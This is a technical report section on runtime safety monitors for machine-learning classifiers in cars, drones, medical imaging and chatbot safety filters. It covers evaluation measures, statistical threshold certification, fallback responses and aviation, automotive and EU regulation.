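If people review the rejected predictions, the threshold may depend on how many they have time to check rather than on a false-alarm rate. Herzog and colleagues measure the share of each month's errors found among the 400 most uncertain predictions, and compare it with the share that 400 random predictions would contain.

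### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and false-alarm rate count predictions, but a designer ultimately cares about what happens to the car or the patient. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures based on consequences. Let S be how safe the system is after a prediction, and M how much of its task it completes. Averaged over all inputs,

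safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

residual hazard = S with perfect predictions − S with the monitor

availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

In the simplest version for a classifier, S is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the shares of inputs that are caught errors, accepted errors and false alarms, as in the runway test. Recall is the safety gain divided by the base model's error rate, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the base model's accuracy.

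A monitor can have a positive safety gain without being able to recognise errors. In one of the paper's experiments, a monitor watched a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary and artificially brightened or darkened images. It had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, so it rejected 22.8% of the images. The residual hazard was 0.251, so the monitor caught 22.8% of the errors, the same share that rejecting images at random would be expected to catch.

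The measures are most useful when S and M describe the whole system. Guérin and colleagues tested monitors for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians and for a drone making an emergency landing. They scored each monitor twice, first by counting errors and then by assessing the consequences.

| Test and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
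| Car, collisions and time stopped | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone, unsafe landing sites accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured |
| Drone, safety of the final landing site | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured |

Judged by errors alone, the car's monitor performed well, catching about three quarters of them with little downside. But it prevented only half of the collisions. It also reduced driving time by 80 percentage points, because the car stopped at the first alarm and stayed stopped for the rest of the simulation. The drone's monitor could even make a landing more dangerous by rejecting safe sites. If it rejected every candidate site, the drone shut off its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was.

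*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later adopted the three measures because ordinary precision and recall treat every perception error as equally hazardous. Weighting errors by harm can greatly change how well a monitor scores. For example, if 70 of 75 confident errors each do 1 unit of harm and the other 5 each do 100, a monitor that catches 45 of the minor errors and none of the severe ones has a recall of 60% but removes only 45 of the 570 units of harm, or about 8%.

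Chow's rule can also take differences in harm into account. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a cost of L and an unnecessary refusal a cost of C. A language model should then answer a question only if its probability of being correct is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the required probability is 0.73 when the penalty for an error is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. A sign classifier could similarly use a stricter threshold for predicted classes that would be dangerous to act on if wrong.

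### An early benchmark with poor results

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors: one that tried to reconstruct the input, Outside-the-Box, and ODIN, which used adjusted confidence scores. The 79 test datasets contained new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions such as snow, and deliberate attacks. The researchers concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

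The main measure in these tests was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right, 0 if the decisions are no better than random, and −1 if every decision is wrong. Unlike recall, it is low for a monitor that rejects everything. When snow was added to CIFAR-10 images, Outside-the-Box flagged every altered image but also every ordinary one, so its recall was 100% and its coefficient was 0. Results also varied sharply with the conditions. The reconstruction monitor's coefficient was 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog.

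Adding a monitor also made the system worse on familiar inputs, which recall alone would not have shown. For ordinary traffic signs, the coefficient was 0.96 for the classifier alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. However, the monitors had to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than confident errors, and the researchers had to choose some of the thresholds themselves, so better settings might have helped.

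### How many errors a test needs

The precision of a measured recall depends on the number of confident errors in the test set, which may be small even if the set is large. The 10,000 images in the invented example contain only 75. If the monitor catches 45 of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 75) ≈ 0.11

The true recall is plausibly anywhere from 49% to 71%. Halving that range requires four times as many errors, or 300, and so about 40,000 labelled images. The false-alarm rate is much more precise because it comes from 8,500 correct predictions. A measured rate of 5% has a margin of about half a percentage point.

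Comparing two methods on the same errors is somewhat easier, because only the errors that one catches and the other misses matter. Suppose the monitor catches 45 errors and a stricter threshold catches 38, with 11 caught only by the monitor and 4 only by the threshold. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the test would not settle which is better.

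A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent accepted predictions is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so an error-free test of this size shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 accepted predictions without an error.

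These calculations assume independent examples, which video frames of one traffic sign are not. They also leave out differences between training runs.

### How to certify a threshold

A developer who needs a limit on selective risk can choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The calculation starts with one fixed rule and a set of labelled calibration images that played no part in training. Suppose the rule accepts m of these images and k of the accepted predictions are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ:

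sum over j from 0 to k of (m choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

With no errors, this becomes (1 − b)^m = δ, the calculation used above for 3,000 predictions. The bound is too high to be useful if m is small, but it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one undermines the guarantee, because the winner may simply have had a lucky sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this by dividing δ among the thresholds they try:

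1. Sort the calibration images by confidence, and choose a target error rate and δ.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the ranking and calculate its upper bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, try accepting more images. Otherwise, try accepting fewer.
4. Keep halving the remaining range. With 5,000 images this takes 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13.

If each of 13 bounds fails with probability at most δ/13, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. This argument requires thresholds that do not depend on the labels, but the search uses the labels from one step to choose the next threshold. The published proof does not account for this. Fixing the list of thresholds in advance avoids the problem.

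Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a CIFAR-10 network that was about 93.5% accurate, using a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001. They report 78.6% coverage and an error rate of 0.92% on separate test images. But their reported upper bound of 0.99% appears too low, because the calibration figures correspond to about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The general approach is still useful, but developers should recalculate the published guarantees before relying on them.

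### A worked case with 1,000 images

*ShiftGuard* fixes its thresholds in advance. It compares five scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 92.92%: confidence, entropy, feature distance, and two combinations of these. The procedure for a target of 5% is as follows:

1. Using separate images, fix 21 candidate thresholds for each score before looking at any calibration labels.
2. Count all the rules under consideration. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes make 315.
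3. Divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by 315, which leaves about 0.016% for each rule.
4. Calculate each rule's upper bound from its accepted images and errors.
5. Among rules that accept at least 20 calibration images and have a bound of at most 5%, choose the one that accepts the most. If there are none, certify nothing and reject every input.

The chosen entropy rule accepted the classifier's predictions on 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of those predictions were wrong, an observed error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.7% for a single rule chosen in advance, but allowing for the choice among 315 rules raises it to 4.03%. On the 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.82% of the predictions, and 2.05% of those were wrong.

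| Score | Coverage certified with 250 images | With 500 images | With 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

The failures with 250 images occurred because a sample that small allows very few errors. At this level of certainty, a rule can meet the 5% target only if it accepts at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. When test images were ranked by distance, 2.24% of the predictions for the most trusted 70% were wrong, so about 4 errors would be expected in 175 accepted images. For entropy, the expected number is about 1. Even the entropy rule needed some luck, since 175 accepted images would contain no errors only about a third of the time.

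These results come from one dataset, one training run and a simple distance, so they do not prove that feature distances are useless. They suggest that a developer with few labelled images should compare only a few rules. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% when comparing 315 rules would take about 8,700 accepted images without an error, compared with about 3,000 for a single rule.

The same method can certify a system with both a confidence threshold and a monitor. The developer freezes both models, fixes a list of threshold pairs and calculates a bound for each pair. Twenty-one values for each threshold make 441 pairs, so a short list is better. The certificate covers the average error rate among accepted predictions. It does not limit the error rate for any particular class or subgroup, or measure how many confident errors the monitor catches.

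### The certificate assumes similar inputs

The guarantee covers only inputs drawn independently from the same population as the calibration images. If those images were all taken in summer, adding more summer images would tighten the guaranteed bound but would not make it apply to winter. Retraining the base model or the monitor invalidates the guarantee.

Herzog and colleagues tested malware classifiers on Android apps in the order they appeared, over the 30 months to December 2024. Detection performance declined for every method, even though they updated the classifiers each month with newly labelled apps. They also reset the rejection threshold each month, using the previous six months' scores but no labels.

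Resetting a threshold in this way helps keep the number of rejected apps near a target, but it cannot control how many accepted predictions are wrong. For most of the classifiers, rejecting apps at the reset threshold lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps. To renew a certificate on selective risk, a developer needs newly labelled inputs from the current conditions, chosen at random and not only from the cases the monitor rejected.

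## What should the system do when the monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a better option than acting on the rejected prediction. It can stop or restrict its operation, consult another sensor or model, ask a person, or replace the prediction. The choice depends mainly on the time available and the consequences of a false alarm, because most alarms about confident predictions are likely to be false.

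| Response | When it is available | Time it takes | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop or restricted operation | The system can reach a safe state without the rejected prediction | Seconds | Lost service, and sometimes a new hazard |
| Second sensor or model | It is already installed and fails on different inputs | Milliseconds to seconds | Some computation |
| Human review | The case can wait and a reviewer is free | Minutes to days | The reviewer's time and a longer queue |
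| Automatic correction | Knowing that the prediction is wrong is enough to find a better one | Milliseconds | A new error |

### Stopping or slowing down

The most common response, according to Ferreira and colleagues, is to switch to a simpler controller that does not rely on the faulty component. This is hard when that component recognises objects, because the simpler controller usually has no other way to detect what is on the road. Designers therefore tend to have the system hand control to a human driver or trigger emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when the car has to react fast, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

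At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres per second. The table assumes that the driver needs five seconds to take over and that the car brakes at 8 or 3 metres per second squared.

| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame, at 30 frames per second | 0.03 s | 1 m |
| Emergency braking to a stop | 4.5 s | 81 m |
| Handover to the driver | 5 s | 181 m |
| Gentle braking to a stop | 12 s | 217 m |

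False alarms rule out drastic options, such as an emergency stop, as a first response. If the car passes one speed limit sign per kilometre and the monitor rejects 5% of correct readings, it raises six or seven false alarms an hour. Nobody would accept an emergency stop every ten minutes, and the stops would cause collisions.

A restriction is milder. If the monitor rejects a speed-limit reading of 80, the car can keep to its current limit until the next sign, so a false alarm causes only a small delay. Vardal and colleagues built a road-sign monitor with an intermediate level of this kind. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system unable to decide between "car" and "truck" could report a less specific class, "vehicle". This works if both classes call for the same response.

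### Asking a second source

A second source can be another camera frame, a backup sensor, or a sensor that is too slow or power-hungry for constant use. The system can also try to repair the image, for example by removing haze, and run the classifier again. Dario and colleagues point out that an independent source is hard to find for vision tasks, because there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks. More frames of the same sign help if brief glare caused the error, but not if the classifier misreads that type of sign every time.

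The main benefit of a second source is that it can cancel false alarms before they trigger an expensive fallback. In the first section's invented example, the monitor raises 470 alarms, of which 45 are right. Suppose the second source confirms 95% of the correct predictions and, wrongly, 20% of the errors:

| | Alarms | Cancelled by the second source | Passed to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 425 | 404 | 21 |
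| Errors | 45 | 9 | 36 |

The fallback now handles 57 alarms instead of 470, and 63% of them are right instead of 10%. On the motorway, this would reduce the false alarms that reach the fallback to about one every three hours. But the system also accepts 9 errors it had already caught, and it will accept more if the two sources tend to fail on the same inputs.

Consulting the second source only after an alarm also saves computation. The monitor rejects about 5.5% of the confident predictions it examines. If a second model needs ten times as much computation as the base model, running it only on the rejected predictions would add about 55% to the base model's computation on the examined inputs, compared with 1,000% if it ran on all of them. The second model must still be fast enough to produce a result before the system has to act.

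### Human review and its limits

Most X-rays can wait minutes or hours, so a radiology department can use a response that is unavailable to a car at speed. A false alarm costs a few minutes of a radiologist's time and creates no physical danger. The limit is the number of cases that radiologists can read:

maximum rejection rate = review time available / (number of inputs × time per review)

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 X-rays a day, and the hospital has six hours of radiologist time a day to review rejected cases, at three minutes each. The hospital can then handle a rejection rate of at most 360 / (1,000 × 3) = 12%, or 120 X-rays a day. At the rates in the invented example, the confidence threshold alone rejects about 142 a day and the monitor adds 47, so the backlog would grow by about 70 X-rays a day.

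Waiting times rise sharply even before the department reaches this limit. If cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the simplest queueing model gives

average time until a case is finished = 1 / (review capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 120 cases a day and 114 arrive, a case takes a sixth of a review day on average, or one hour. If 119 arrive, it takes a full review day. A threshold that uses all the review capacity therefore leaves patients waiting, and an urgent case such as a collapsed lung needs a separate, faster route.

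A department with limited capacity also has to choose which rejections to review. In the invented example, 425 of the threshold's 1,425 rejections are errors (30%), compared with 45 of the monitor's 470 (10%), so an hour spent reviewing the threshold's rejections finds about three times as many errors. Adding the monitor's alarms to the queue then makes sense only if confident errors do more harm, or if the monitor's strongest alarms are correct more often than the threshold's weakest rejections. Sorting all the cases by estimated probability of error multiplied by harm would account for both possibilities.

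Reviewers also have to judge the image independently, because people tend to follow a confident prediction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### When correcting beats rejecting

Automatic correction needs neither a reviewer nor a safe state. With two classes, a system that knows a prediction is wrong also knows the right answer. Let q be the probability that the prediction is wrong, H the harm from an error in either direction, and c the harm from a fallback. The expected harm is then

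keep the prediction: q × H

flip it: (1 − q) × H

reject it: c

An extension of Chow's rule uses the probability q that a prediction is wrong, the harm c of a fallback, and the harm H of an error. The system should reject the prediction when q is between c/H and 1 − c/H, and flip it only when q is above that range. If an error is 100 times as bad as a fallback, the system should keep predictions with q below 1%, flip those with q above 99%, and reject the rest. If an error is at most twice as bad as a fallback, or there is no fallback, it should flip whenever q is above 50%.

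Few monitors come close to 99%. If the classifier in the invented example had two classes and the system flipped every prediction that raised an alarm, it would fix 45 errors and create 425. Accepted errors would rise from 75 to 455.

### Skin lesions and prostate tissue

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) adds two small models to an ordinary image classifier. Each is a set of decision trees whose only input is the classifier's class probabilities.

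1. The classifier predicts a class, such as one of seven types of skin lesion.
2. The first added model estimates whether the prediction is wrong. If not, the prediction stands.
3. If so, the second one estimates whether the error is dangerous. If not, the prediction still stands.
4. If the error seems dangerous, the system switches to the most probable class in the opposite group.

The two groups are benign and malignant lesions. A dangerous error, which the paper calls "non-human", is mistaking a benign lesion for a malignant one or the reverse. Mistaking one type of benign lesion for another does not count. The additions take 0.1 milliseconds per image and increase total computing time by less than 2%.

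Dangerous errors fell by 34.1% on skin lesions and by 12.57% on images of prostate tissue. The breakdown of the errors makes the first result much less reassuring:

| | Skin: before | Skin: after | Prostate: before | Prostate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant called benign | 67 | 70 | 136 | 115 |
| Benign called malignant | 153 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| All dangerous errors | 220 | 145 | 191 | 167 |
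| Other errors | 94 | 105 | 479 | 487 |
| Correct | 1,198 | 1,262 | 1,452 | 1,468 |

On skin lesions, the entire reduction came from benign lesions that the classifier had called malignant. There were 78 fewer of these false suspicions but three more missed cancers, an increase that could be chance. The three extra misses outweigh the reduction if a missed cancer does more than 26 times as much harm as a false suspicion. Counting errors of every kind, the system misclassified 97 malignant lesions both before and after the correction.

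The prostate result is smaller but more useful, because 21 of the 24 errors removed were cancers misclassified as benign. It is also somewhat surprising, because the model that detects errors was barely better than chance on these images. About half of its alarms were false, and its published scores imply it caught only about a tenth of the errors.

On skin lesions, a version of the classifier's network that distinguished only benign from malignant achieved about four fifths of the full system's improvement, with no correction step. The original classifier put 85.5% of lesions in the right group, the two-group version 89.4%, and the full system 90.4%.

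The paper does not report results by confidence level, so it is unclear how many of the corrected errors were confident ones. The added models were also trained on the classifier's own training images, where the classifier probably makes fewer confident errors than it does on new images.

### Flipping the verdicts of safety classifiers

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model to label each exchange "safe" or "unsafe" and block the unsafe ones. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the probability that such a verdict is wrong and flip it if that probability is above 50%. Their monitor is a logistic regression that reads the safety classifier's internal features. It has one version for "safe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by letting something harmful through, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something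 harmless. Two versions performed better than a single one in all 60 comparisons.

The training labels came from a language model that judged each exchange against a written policy. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets and compared the final verdicts with labels from human annotators. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns use the judge's labels.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the judge | Agreement with people | Missed unsafe items caught | Harmless items blocked |
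|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 | 70 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 38 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 | 81 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 | 35 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 | 29 | 3.8 → 2.6 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 | 55 | 0.5 → 2.8 |

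Flipping the classifier's decision improved agreement with the judge in all six cases, but in three of them it also blocked more harmless items. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of harmless items blocked rose almost fivefold.

Agreement with human labels fell in two cases, most clearly for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, where disagreements rose from 1.3% to 4.3%. WildGuard had been trained on similar data and already matched the annotators closely, while the judge matched them only 93% of the time. The corrections therefore moved WildGuard's verdicts towards the judge's, including its mistakes. Some of that change may be intended, because the method is meant to enforce the company's own policy rather than the annotators' views.

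This study is more informative about confident errors than the work on medical images. Sandoval and Topcu also tried a monitor that received only the classifier's output score. It caught a share of the classifier's missed unsafe items that was 10 to 48 percentage points lower than the version with internal features caught. Their explanation is that the classifier tends to be confident when it labels an unsafe item "safe", so its score gives little warning.

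### Using alarms to repair the system

Alarms can also show that the classifier or the monitor needs new data. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this by gradually adding a new kind of harmful content to one classifier's traffic. When the monitor's error estimates rose far enough to trigger an alarm, people would label a new sample and the developer would retrain the monitor. This restored the required performance in 79 of 100 simulated cases, typically with 600 labels. The other cases would have required retraining the classifier. Alarms also occurred in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic, so some labelling would be wasted.

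Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar practice in industry, where companies store many camera frames to label and use for retraining later. The sample should include both accepted and rejected predictions, as it should when a certificate is renewed.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation has the most specific guidance. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and several of its objectives concern monitoring during operation:

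| Objective | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in its output |
| EXP-05 | Check that inputs stay within the specified operating conditions |
| EXP-06 | Check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Check that confidence stays within the specified level |
| HF-31 | Diagnose a failure and inform the user |
| HF-32 | Propose a solution to the user |

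A further objective, EXP-08, asks developers to record the results of the three checks.

None of these objectives mentions confident errors. A developer could apparently meet EXP-07 with a simple confidence threshold, which accepts every confident error. But EXP-04 allows any indication of confidence based on measurements or on quantified uncertainty, so a developer could use a monitor's estimate instead of the classifier's own probability. HF-31 would be harder to meet with a loss-based monitor. Under the guidance, the system should explain what went wrong and why, but such a monitor reports only that the image resembles ones on which the base model did badly.

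The concept paper is not binding, and EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until August. The proposal adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during operation, so such a system could not rely on human review as its fallback.

EASA is also preparing binding rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and still described them as a proposal in September 2026. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), is meant to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

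For road vehicles, the main documents are voluntary standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough, such as when a camera misreads a sign. Its remedies include restricting the function and handing control to the driver, and it calls for monitoring vehicles in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI and includes measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must later renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw. Its scope covers "output insufficiencies" of AI components, which include confident errors, but it does not distinguish them from low-confidence ones.

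The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its requirements for high-risk systems directly to many medical devices. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output and halt it safely, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. Neither article requires a runtime monitor or limits confident errors. The requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

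The Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors, and EASA's proposed specifications are meant to do this for aviation.
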